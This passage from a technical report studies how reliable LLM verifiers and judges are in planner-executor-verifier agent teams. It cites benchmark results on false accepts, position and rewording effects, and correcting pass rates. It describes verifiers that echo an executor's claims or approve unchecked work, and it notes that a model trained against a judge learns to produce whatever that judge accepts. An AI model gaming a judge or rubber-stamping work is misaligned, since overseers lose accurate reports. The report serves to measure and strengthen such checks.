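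Some of the pass rates must reflect more than judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 28.9% of tasks as a full team and 1.1% without the verifier, yet it passed 31.1% when it worked alone without the full requirements. The sign-off file may be part of the explanation, because TeamBench's default grader fails any run without a valid one, and solo agents often forget to write it. *Global Coherence* reports that removing this penalty shrank the team's lead over a fully informed single agent from 19.5 points to 4.9, which is no longer significant. The comparison of 13 models was already graded without the penalty, so the file or the software around it may still affect the results in some other way.

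Removing a verifier also removes its extra model calls and the further attempts it gives the executor. One useful control is a dummy verifier that accepts everything and writes the same file as the real one. If the team does no better with the real verifier than with the dummy, the verdicts add nothing. A second control could give the executor the same number of extra attempts, with a neutral request to check its work.

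Kim and colleagues found that teams helped most on hard tasks. When they sorted the 155 tasks by the solo agent's score, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent in the lowest fifth and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in each of the top three fifths. Part of this pattern would appear even if teams and solo agents were equally good. A task can land in the lowest fifth because the solo run was unlucky, and another run will then tend to score higher. A team also has little room to improve on a solo score of 0.95. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and comparing the team with a second set would remove the effect of luck.

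A planner's information helps only if the executor uses it. On 15 tasks, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The true loss is probably smaller, since an executor can follow a rule without repeating its wording. Planning was more valuable when the planner had a tool that the executor lacked, such as a security scanner. On five such tasks, the analysis with the tool added 15.7 points, though the tests used only Gemini models.

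### Swapping models between roles

Kim and colleagues then assigned three compact models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, to the three roles in all $3^3 = 27$ possible ways. Each team attempted 25 tasks in three versions, for 75 runs per team and 2,025 overall. The best team, with Gemini as planner and Haiku in the other two roles, passed 26.7% of its runs and cost \$20.52 in total. Haiku in all three roles passed 22.7% for \$39.58, and GPT-5.4 Mini in all three passed 18.7% for \$2.09.

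These rankings are not a good basis for choosing a team. From one version of the tasks to another, the rank correlation between the teams' scores was only 0.09 to 0.28. This is about what one would expect, because with 25 tasks and a pass rate near 17%, the standard error of a single score is about 8 percentage points. Averages over all nine teams that have the same model in one role are steadier, since each covers 675 runs. The published pass rates give these averages:

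| Model | As planner | As executor | As verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.5% | 19.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 17.5% | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 16.5% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

Haiku was the best executor and GPT-5.4 Mini the best verifier, each by two or three points. A company that used its best executor as the verifier would have chosen Haiku instead of GPT-5.4 Mini. The gaps are small and chance could explain some of them, so this is some evidence, but not proof, that the two jobs need different models.

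### What the verifiers passed

The same 2,025 runs also provide the error rates of the three verifiers, because Kim and colleagues compared each verdict with the deterministic grader:

| Verifier | Runs with a verdict (of 675) | Failing work accepted | Passing work rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 0.70 |
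| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 0.52 |
| All three | 1,083 | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (7%) | 0.72 |

Gemini-3 Flash was hardly better than chance. The other two verifiers rejected almost no good work, but they accepted a third or more of the bad work. The lower a verifier's false-accept rate, the higher the average pass rate of its teams. With only three verifiers, this ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

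The pooled false-accept rate of 49.4% is correct, but the paper prints the wrong sample size, 1,083, next to it. The appendix shows that the verifiers accepted 384 failing submissions and rejected 394, for a total of 778. GPT-5.4 Mini supplied more than half of those verdicts, so the pooled rate depends heavily on it. A simple average of the three verifiers' rates would be 58%.

Another 942 runs ended without a valid verdict, because of software errors, timeouts or verifiers that never finished. What this means for the false-accept rate depends on what the system does with unreviewed work. If it blocks such work, and if all 942 submissions were bad, the rate is

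$$\frac{384}{778 + 942} = 22.3\%$$

Kim and colleagues report this as their conservative estimate. If the system releases whatever the verifier has not rejected, the rate under the same assumption is $(384 + 942)/(778 + 942)$, or 77%. A company should therefore decide what happens after a timeout before it calculates this rate, and count missing verdicts separately for each candidate.

The deterministic grader can also be wrong. If it fails good work and the verifier accepts that work, the verifier's correct decision counts as a false accept. On 57 tasks that passed an audit of the grader, the false-accept rate was lower, at 38.7%. The audit relied partly on solutions written by models, but the lower rate suggests that grader errors may explain some of the verifier's apparent mistakes.

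Kim and colleagues inspected the false accepts and describe three patterns:

- **Optimistic verdicts.** The verifier approves the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Haiku did this most often.
- **Echo verdicts.** The verifier repeats the executor's claim that the work is complete without checking it against the requirements. This was most common with Gemini-3 Flash.
- **Rewriting.** The verifier tries to edit the code instead of judging it.

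Haiku was much stricter outside the team. In a separate audit, the three models labelled 285 runs as pass or fail from the requirements, a summary of the files and the verifier's sign-off. With the grader's verdict hidden, Haiku passed 10.9% of them and GPT-5.4 Mini 9.5%, while the grader itself had passed 14.4%. Gemini-3 Flash passed 53.3%. As a verifier in a team, Haiku had approved 72% of the submissions on which it gave a verdict, although only 30% were good. The runs and the inputs differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. But it is a warning that a judge which looks strict in an isolated test may become lenient when it works with an executor. (The three models agreed closely only when the prompt revealed the grader's verdict. Their kappa was 0.74 with it and 0.07 without it.)

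People in the same role were lenient too. In a small pilot, 11 teams of three people worked under the same permissions, and all 11 verifiers approved their team's work. On regrading, the work met 60% of the checks on average and no team's work passed them all, although the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests.

### Planner and executor pairs

TeamBench used compact models and mostly software tasks. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested larger models in five domains: general tool use, medical records, financial documents, competition maths and software repair. Their benchmark, AgentCARD, pairs a planner with an executor and records accuracy and cost. Four models filled the two roles in all 16 combinations. These are the accuracies for software repair:

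| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1% | 49.1% | 20.2% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 65.8% | 54.7% | 68.0% |

MiniMax-M2.7 solved only 20.2% of the tasks when it was both planner and executor, the worst result in the table. When it executed GPT-5.4's plans, the pair solved 76.2%, the best result of any team. When MiniMax-M2.7 planned and GPT-5.4 executed, they solved 48.1%. Jiang and colleagues report that the best model for a role differed from the best model for the whole task in four of the five domains.

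The table also shows that there may be no single best executor. MiniMax was the best executor for GPT-5.4's plans, Claude for its own, and GLM for MiniMax's and its own. A role swap measures how a model performs with its current partners, so the company would have to repeat the verifier test after changing the executor.

A mixed team may look good merely because one of its models is expensive. Jiang and colleagues therefore compare it with a mixture of the two single-model teams that costs the same. If the mixed team's cost lies a share $w$ of the way from the first single-model team's cost to the second's, the baseline is

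$$\text{acc}_{\text{base}} = (1 - w)\,\text{acc}_1 + w\,\text{acc}_2$$

For GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax executing, the published result implies that $w$ is 0.75. The baseline is then $0.25 \times 68.2 + 0.75 \times 20.2 = 32.2\%$, and the team beats it by 44 points. This overstates the gain for a developer who could also choose another single-model team. When Jiang and colleagues compared the team with the best of all four single-model teams at the same cost, the gain shrank to 8 points. The largest gains in three other domains also shrank, from 27.8 to 6.7 points for tool use, from 16.7 to 9.4 for maths and from 12.4 to 2.2 for medical records. In finance, the four models were too similar for pairing to matter.

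Picking the highest of 16 scores also favours lucky teams. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues repeatedly chose the best team on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The team chosen most often ranked first overall in four domains and second in finance. This is more reassuring than TeamBench's unstable ranks, but some agreement is automatic because the overall ranking includes the tasks used to choose the team. A language model also graded the maths answers, so its errors affect those scores.

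### Dividing the credit between roles

Suppose that a company can afford a stronger model in one role and wants to know where it would help most. The benefit of a better planner may depend on whether the executor can carry out its plans. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, handles this by averaging over both orders in which the company could upgrade the roles. Let $a_{SW}$ be the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, $a_{WS}$ the accuracy with a weak planner and a strong executor, and so on. The planner's and the executor's shares of the gain are

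$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SW} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{WS})$$

$$\phi_E = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{WS} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{SW})$$

Here are invented results for the leave system:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 60% | 74% |
| Strong planner | 64% | 86% |

If the company upgrades the planner first, the planner adds 4 points (from 60 to 64). If it upgrades the executor first, the planner then adds 12 (from 74 to 86). The planner's average gain is $\phi_P = 8$. The executor adds 14 points if upgraded first and 22 if upgraded second, so its average gain is $\phi_E = 18$. The two averages add up to the full gain of 26 points.

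The executor clearly matters more here, but the averages don't predict the result of a single upgrade. A company that replaces only the planner will gain 4 points, not 8, so it should base that decision on the table cell that matches its own situation. The average is more useful for describing which role limits a system when the company hasn't yet chosen its models.

Jiang and colleagues calculated these values for several pairs of weaker and stronger models. When they replaced the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with the 27-billion version, the planner's share was 29.0 points for medical records and the executor's was 3.0. In finance, the executor's share was 34.3 and the planner's was −5.7, so the larger model's plans made the results worse. The same role usually had the larger share with other pairs of models, but sometimes by very little. For tool use, when they replaced MiniMax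 with GLM, the planner's share was 1.4 points and the executor's was 2.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

Extending the method to a planner, an executor and a verifier requires results for $2^3 = 8$ teams. *Agents that Matter* also computes Shapley values, but by removing roles instead of upgrading them. Its values therefore measure how much the current system depends on a role, not how much a better model would add.

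### A verifier that reviews the plan

Jiang and colleagues also added a verifier to their planner and executor. It reviewed the plan before the executor started, and never saw the finished work. The instructions told it to approve the plan unless it found a concrete defect, and the planner could revise the plan up to twice. MiniMax-M2.7 was always the executor, and the domain was general tool use:

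| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

Without a verifier, GPT-5.4's plans led to 80.4% accuracy and GLM's to 69.9%, so GPT-5.4 was the better planner. Accuracy rose by 13.9 points when GPT-5.4 reviewed GLM's plans, but fell by 5.1 points when GLM reviewed GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could plan better than the planner.

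GLM's review of its own plans added 4.6 points, so a reviewer that is only as good at planning as the planner may also help a little. But the only team to beat GPT-5.4 planning without a verifier was the one in which GPT-5.4 reviewed GLM's plans. Its lead of 3.4 points is not far above the margin of error. That team was also slightly cheaper (\$0.039 per task compared with \$0.042), because reviewing a short plan costs less than writing one.

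The researchers report the same pattern in finance, where Qwen3.5-27B as verifier raised one team's accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%. They give no score for Qwen3.5-27B as planner with that team's executor, so we can't tell whether it was the better planner there. The trial is also limited evidence about the leave verifier, because that verifier judges finished answers instead of plans.

### Judging with other models' messages in view

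An echo verdict suggests that the executor's message influenced the verifier, but it doesn't prove this, because the verifier might have approved the same work without the message. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, designed an experiment that separates the two possibilities:

1. A model answers a question on its own in one to three sentences.
2. It reads statements that the researchers wrote and attributed to six named people. All are correct, all repeat the same wrong answer, or half are of each kind.
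3. It answers again.
4. A judge rates the new answer from 1 to 5 without the six statements in view ("blind").
5. The judge rates the identical answer again with the statements in view ("informed").

Both ratings are of the same answer, so a difference between them can't come from the answer. The questions came from three public sets, 500 from each. Four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both answered questions and judged answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged answers on one of the sets, TruthfulQA.

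On TruthfulQA, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that an answer endorsed the chosen falsehood was 14.2% when the model just answered twice. It rose to 32.6% after six wrong statements and fell to 9.0% after six correct ones. Wrong statements did more harm when one of the six people had a title such as "team leader". The average was then 39.7%, compared with 25.5% when all six had ordinary names.

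The statements also changed the judges' ratings of identical answers, but in different directions. Guerra and colleagues summarise each judge's reaction in a number $\gamma$. It is positive if the judge rates answers higher when the visible statements are all correct and lower when they are all wrong, and negative if it does the opposite:

| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
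| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |

A value of +0.64 multiplies the odds of a rating above any given mark by about 1.9 when all the statements are correct, and divides them by the same factor when all are wrong. The effects on the two GPT models were much smaller.

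A positive $\gamma$ doesn't mean the judge follows the crowd, because the statistical model doesn't include whether the answer agreed with the statements. If a judge reads six people stating a falsehood and then lowers its rating of an answer that repeats it, the lower rating may be more accurate. The statistical model also assumes that right and wrong statements shift a judge's ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it can't detect a judge that becomes stricter whenever it sees any discussion.

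The judges' ratings were unreliable. Without a reference answer, the four open judges gave known correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they had one. They also agreed little with one another on the same answers. The models were small, the "people" were artificial, and the discussion lasted one round, so the results can't be used to predict how a strong verifier will react to a real executor's messages. Developers can still apply the design directly to their own teams of models.

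Suppose that the leave system's executor reads another agent's misleading note and revises its answers. In this invented example, the judge's average mark is 3.8 before the note. Afterwards it is 3.4 if the judge sees only the answers and 3.7 if it also sees the note:

$$\underbrace{3.7 - 3.8}_{\text{observed change: } -0.1} = \underbrace{(3.4 - 3.8)}_{\text{change in the answers: } -0.4} + \underbrace{(3.7 - 3.4)}_{\text{change in the judge: } +0.3}$$

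A developer who always shows the judge the whole exchange would conclude that the note did almost no harm.

### Testing verifiers on saved work and in live runs

In TeamBench's role swaps, each of the three verifiers gave verdicts on a different selection of runs, and its earlier objections could have changed the submissions it later judged. For a fairer comparison, the company saves the executor's first answers to 200 questions before any verifier has commented. Every candidate verifier judges all of these answers, once with the executor's messages and once without. Then each candidate works in the live system, and so does the dummy verifier that accepts everything.

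Suppose that 160 of the first answers are good and 40 are bad. The executor gets one chance to revise each returned answer, and the system then releases the revised version. All the numbers are invented:

| | Verifier X | Verifier Y | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers returned | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Good answers returned | 8 of 160 | 40 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.5 |
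| Bad answers that the executor corrects | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Good answers that the executor spoils | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Correct answers in the end | 170 | 162 | 160 |

Verifiers X and Y have the same balanced accuracy on the saved answers, and Y catches more of the bad ones. In the live system, X adds ten correct answers and Y only two, because Y sends so many good answers back to the executor, which makes about a third of them wrong. If the executor left good answers unchanged when the verifier wrongly objected, Y would add 16 correct answers and overtake X without any change to its judging.

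## Checking stability, correcting counts and deciding what a judge may do

In one run on the saved set of 200 answers, Verifier X accepted 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. A second run could give different verdicts on the same answers. The set also has only 40 bad answers, so the 40% could be far from the true rate. The company needs to know how large both effects are before it decides what X may do.

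### Four ways a verdict can change

A verdict on the same answer may change if the judge runs again, the material is in a different order, the prompt is reworded, or a different model is the judge, so each of these needs its own test.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the effect of repetition. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two replies to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

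$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{runs with the most common verdict}}{\text{all runs}}$$

The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight tasks. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie. The replies were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be steadier. However, the chance that two single runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 20%, they differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases.

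Some of the flips may be due to order, because Yagubyan shuffled the two replies between runs. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first reply on 72% of the tasks, but calculates this from the same counts as the flip rate. If "A" in those counts means the first position, a judge that always chose the same reply would appear to flip about half the time. If "A" means a particular reply, the 72% doesn't measure position bias. A company can avoid this ambiguity by repeating runs in a fixed order and testing separately whether swapping the replies changes the verdict.

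Temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, was 1 in the main experiment. Lowering it to 0 reduced the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still split evenly on one task. Anyone who repeats this test should also turn off caching, as Norman and colleagues did in their audit of 21 judges. Otherwise the system may return saved replies, which would make any judge look stable.

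In the same audit, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts when the two replies were swapped on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct choice, it changed 17%. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench. A swap test on easy items can therefore overstate how stable a judge will be on hard ones. The leave verifier has no pair of answers to swap, but the company can shuffle the retrieved passages. Passing an order test doesn't rule out other biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that bias towards certain writing styles was far larger than position bias in all five judges tested.

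Rewording the prompt without changing what it asked for changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases in Yagubyan's study. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt can have different majorities when the pair is very close. A longer prompt can have a more predictable effect. In *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had judges check a response against one rule and then against a larger set that included it. In one example, a chatbot called melatonin generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole set.

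The inconsistency almost always made the judge more lenient, and it grew with the number of rules. Telling the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but training it further and making the rules clearer did. If the company tests its verifier on a prompt with three rules and later adds twenty, it should expect the false-accept rate to rise.

Replacing the judge model is the largest of the four changes, and a newer or bigger model isn't always an improvement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. But on PandaLM, another of the four sets, the 32-billion version scored 76.9%, slightly less than the 1.7-billion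 version's 77.9%. No MiniMax release differed significantly from the previous one on any set.

### Steady and wrong

All four tests measure whether a verdict changes, not whether it is right. If X never considers the French supplement, all 50 runs will accept an answer that omits it, and the flip rate will be zero. Rerunning X on the 16 bad answers it accepted would show which errors it repeats every time and which vary between runs. If it accepts 12 of them every time, repeated runs can help with at most the other four.

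Choi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these properties statistically in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. According to Norman and colleagues, the method separates a judge's consistency from its alignment with people. In principle, a developer could then tell whether a judge disagrees with people because its marks are noisy or because its standards differ from theirs.

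Norman and colleagues warn mainly about raw agreement. Across about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges, agreement with people was much lower when measured by kappa, with a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be one third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was about 10 points.

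A judge's rank also depends on the test set. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences. All 21 judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511 on it, so small differences in score moved a judge many places.

### Whether more votes help

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs brings a judge closer to its own usual verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95% on average. For the 15 least stable tasks, even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%. The study has no independent labels, so the majority may be wrong, although Yagubyan calls departures from it incorrect outcomes.

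To find out whether repeated votes make a judge more accurate, Yang, Hou and Yang measured how strongly the votes' errors are correlated. Their measure, $\rho$, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes on an item are always all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, $\rho$ was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

Their model of voting lets the probability of an error vary from item to item. If the average error rate is $e$, the probability $q$ for a particular item follows a beta distribution:

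$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(es,\ (1-e)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

When $\rho$ is high, most values of $q$ are near 0 or 1, so the judge gets most items right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. Suppose that a verifier accepts 30% of bad answers. By this model, a majority vote would lower the rate as follows:

| Votes | False-accept rate with independent errors | False-accept rate with $\rho = 0.7$ |
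|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 29.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 29.4% |

The model's predictions of panel accuracy were typically within a percentage point of the results, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 points. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict, which is consistent with the shared mistakes that Yue and Vance found. Before paying for more judges, a company that wants a panel should therefore measure how often the judges accept the same bad answers.

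Panels and debates also need a log of unreadable replies. When Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate, accuracy rose by up to 32 points after the first round. But their program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

### How many bad answers a test needs

A false-accept rate depends only on the bad answers in the test. To estimate a rate near $f$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the company needs about

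$$n = \frac{1.96^2 f(1-f)}{m^2}$$

of them. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 5 points, this is $1.96^2 \times 0.25 / 0.05^2 \approx 384$. If one answer in ten is bad, people have to label about 3,840 random answers to find that many. A margin of 10 points takes 96 bad answers, or 960 random ones. X's rate of 40% rests on 40 bad answers, so its margin is about 15 points. The first example in this report, with 5 of 10 bad answers accepted, is compatible with any true rate from about 24% to 76%.

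The calculation applies to each type of fault separately. To know the rate for wrong figures, missing rules, misread rules and misapplied exceptions to within 10 percentage points, the company may need 96 cases of each. Asking the judge ten times about each of 40 answers yields 400 verdicts, but it does not replace testing the judge on 400 different answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes how to estimate the variation due to items, raters and noise, and how to use those estimates to choose the number of items and raters.

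The company can save labelling by having people check every answer a candidate judge rejects and a random tenth of those it accepts, as long as it counts each answer in that tenth as ten. The formula above then no longer gives the margin, because a single bad answer in the tenth has such a large effect.

The labels have to be good as well. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends a kappa of at least 0.61 between two human labellers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which found that it generally takes more than ten raters per item to capture the range of human opinion on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. When only the majority verdict matters, the study found it better to have many items with few raters each. That approach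 suits the leave system, where the policy settles most disagreements.

### Correcting a pass rate

If the company uses X to estimate how many of a system's answers are good, it can correct for X's known errors. Let $g$ be the true share of good answers, $a$ the share of good answers X accepts and $f$ its false-accept rate. As before, the share of all answers that X accepts is

$$r = a\,g + f\,(1-g) = f + (a-f)\,g$$

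and solving for $g$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on imperfect tests:

$$g = \frac{r-f}{a-f}$$

X accepted 84% of the saved answers, with $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.40$. The estimated share of good answers is $(0.84 - 0.40)/(0.95 - 0.40) = 0.80$, which matches the 160 good answers out of 200.

Several recent papers apply this to model judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for dividing the labelling between good and bad outputs, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's statistical properties. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94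 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the model's counts over 65,704 pairs.

The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because $a$ and $f$ are estimates too. If X judges $n$ new answers after a test on $n_{\text{good}}$ good and $n_{\text{bad}}$ bad ones, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\frac{1.96}{a-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{g^2a(1-a)}{n_{\text{good}}} + \frac{(1-g)^2f(1-f)}{n_{\text{bad}}}}$$

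With 1,000 new answers and X's test on 160 good and 40 bad ones, the margin is 8.5 points. Judging a million new answers would reduce it only to 7.4. If the company had instead labelled 200 random new answers and counted the good ones, the margin would have been 5.5 points, without any judge. The correction therefore saves labelling only if the company reuses one calibration for many batches or versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reuse across models requires the judge's error rates to be the same for all of them.

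If the company labels a random sample of every batch anyway, it can use another method from the same paper, PPI++ (a form of "prediction-powered inference"). This starts from the share of good answers in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the judge's verdicts:

$$g = g_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose that 78% of the labelled answers are good, and that the judge accepts 82% of the labelled answers but 84% of the whole batch. The labelled sample is probably slightly worse than the batch, so the estimate should be higher than 78%. With $\lambda = 0.6$, it rises to 79.2%. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and $\lambda$ is near zero if the judge is useless.

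The Rogan-Gladen estimate has no such protection against a poor judge. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. If 80% of the answers are good, it accepts 94% overall, and the formula correctly returns $0.04/0.05 = 80\%$. But if it happens to accept 95% in one batch, the estimate is 100%, and if it accepts 93%, the estimate is 60%. If the judge accepts good and bad answers at the same rate ($a = f$), the formula divides by zero. Zhang and colleagues came close to this case with their coffee-ordering agent. In one batch the automatic check passed every conversation, and no correction can recover a defect rate from that. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimate assumes a judge better than random guessing, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method instead.

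A change in the error rates since calibration is harder to notice. Suppose the company replaces the executor, and the new one writes more convincing wrong answers, so X accepts 60% of them instead of 40%. The true share of good answers is still 80%. X accepts 88% of all answers, and the formula with the old rates gives $(0.88-0.40)/0.55 \approx 87\%$. The company would report an improvement of seven points even though the share of good answers had not changed.

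Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the rates no longer hold. In the earlier example of circular scoring, the verifier accepted all 93 of the answers it had already released. With its original rates of 97.8% and 50%, the formula puts the share of good answers at 105%. However, a plausible result does not prove that the rates still hold.

Correcting for known errors can work better than adding judges. AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* that a regression model calibrated on five labelled datasets had a maximum error of 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

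### Matching the judge to a use

Verifiers X and Y have the same balanced accuracy, but they aren't equally suitable for every job. Suppose that each judges 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, with the error rates from the saved set:

| | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers accepted | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Good answers rejected | 45 of 900 | 225 of 900 |
| All answers rejected | 105 | 305 |
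| Bad answers among those accepted | 4.5% | 2.9% |

**Ranking systems.** A judge can make many mistakes and still rank systems correctly if it makes them equally often on each system. Both verifiers shrink a true difference between two systems by the same factor, 0.55. Errors that favour a particular system are the dangerous ones, so the company should correct each system's score with the judge's error rates for that system. A tidy ranking is not enough evidence that the judge is reliable. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many widely used judges don't follow the scoring scheme they receive, and that the statistical methods behind leaderboards hide this.

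**Screening for human review.** Suppose people read only the answers the judge rejects. X rejects 105, 60 of them bad, and Y rejects 305, 80 of them bad, so with Y they read 200 more answers to find 20 more bad ones. False rejections take up reviewers' time, but false accepts are worse because nobody checks those answers. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the accepted answers to see whether the judge is missing more bad ones than expected from the test.

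**Blocking release.** Every bad answer the verifier accepts reaches an employee, and every good answer it rejects is delayed or withheld. Y stops 20 more bad answers than X but blocks 180 more good ones, so it is the better gate only if releasing a bad answer does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. If the company wants at most 1% of released answers to be bad, a verifier that rejects 5% of good answers can accept at most about 8.6% of bad ones. Neither X nor Y comes near this. Showing with 95% confidence that a verifier meets this limit takes a test with at least 34 bad answers, even if the verifier rejects all of them.

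**Supplying a training signal.** Errors do the most harm here when they are concentrated in one kind of answer, as with the former capitals, so the company should check both error rates by category. It also needs fresh labels during training. The model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts, including bad answers, so the false-accept rate can rise even if the judge stays the same.

Google published general guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises its three parts:

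1. Measure stability by scoring the same output several times. Large swings suggest that the scoring instructions are too ambiguous.
2. Compare the judge with human experts by a measure that corrects for chance.
3. Use several judges. Separate judges can each score one quality, such as accuracy or tone, and at least two different models should score the same output.

The first two parts suit any of the four uses, but they don't establish whether a judge is good enough for a particular use. Large swings can also come from answers that are close in quality, as in Yagubyan's study, and the company can't tell from a kappa how many bad answers will get through. When two models disagree about an answer, that is a good reason to send it to a person, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because judges often make the same mistakes.

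### When to test again

The company should repeat the test when it changes the judge's model, instructions or inputs. It should also do so when it replaces the executor, rewrites its policies or opens the system to employees in another country, because these changes alter the answers the judge evaluates even though the judge itself stays the same.

Norman and colleagues, who ran their audit within five weeks, warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without telling customers. The company can detect these updates by running the verifier on the same 200 answers every week. If a rerun normally changes three or four verdicts but one week changes 20, the model behind the verifier has probably changed.

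The weekly run can't detect a new kind of mistake by the executor, because the saved answers don't contain it. To detect one, people have to label a fresh random sample of live answers, including ones that the verifier accepted. If the sample suggests that the false-accept rate has risen above the limit for blocking release, the company can let the verifier keep flagging answers but have people approve the rest until a full test is complete.
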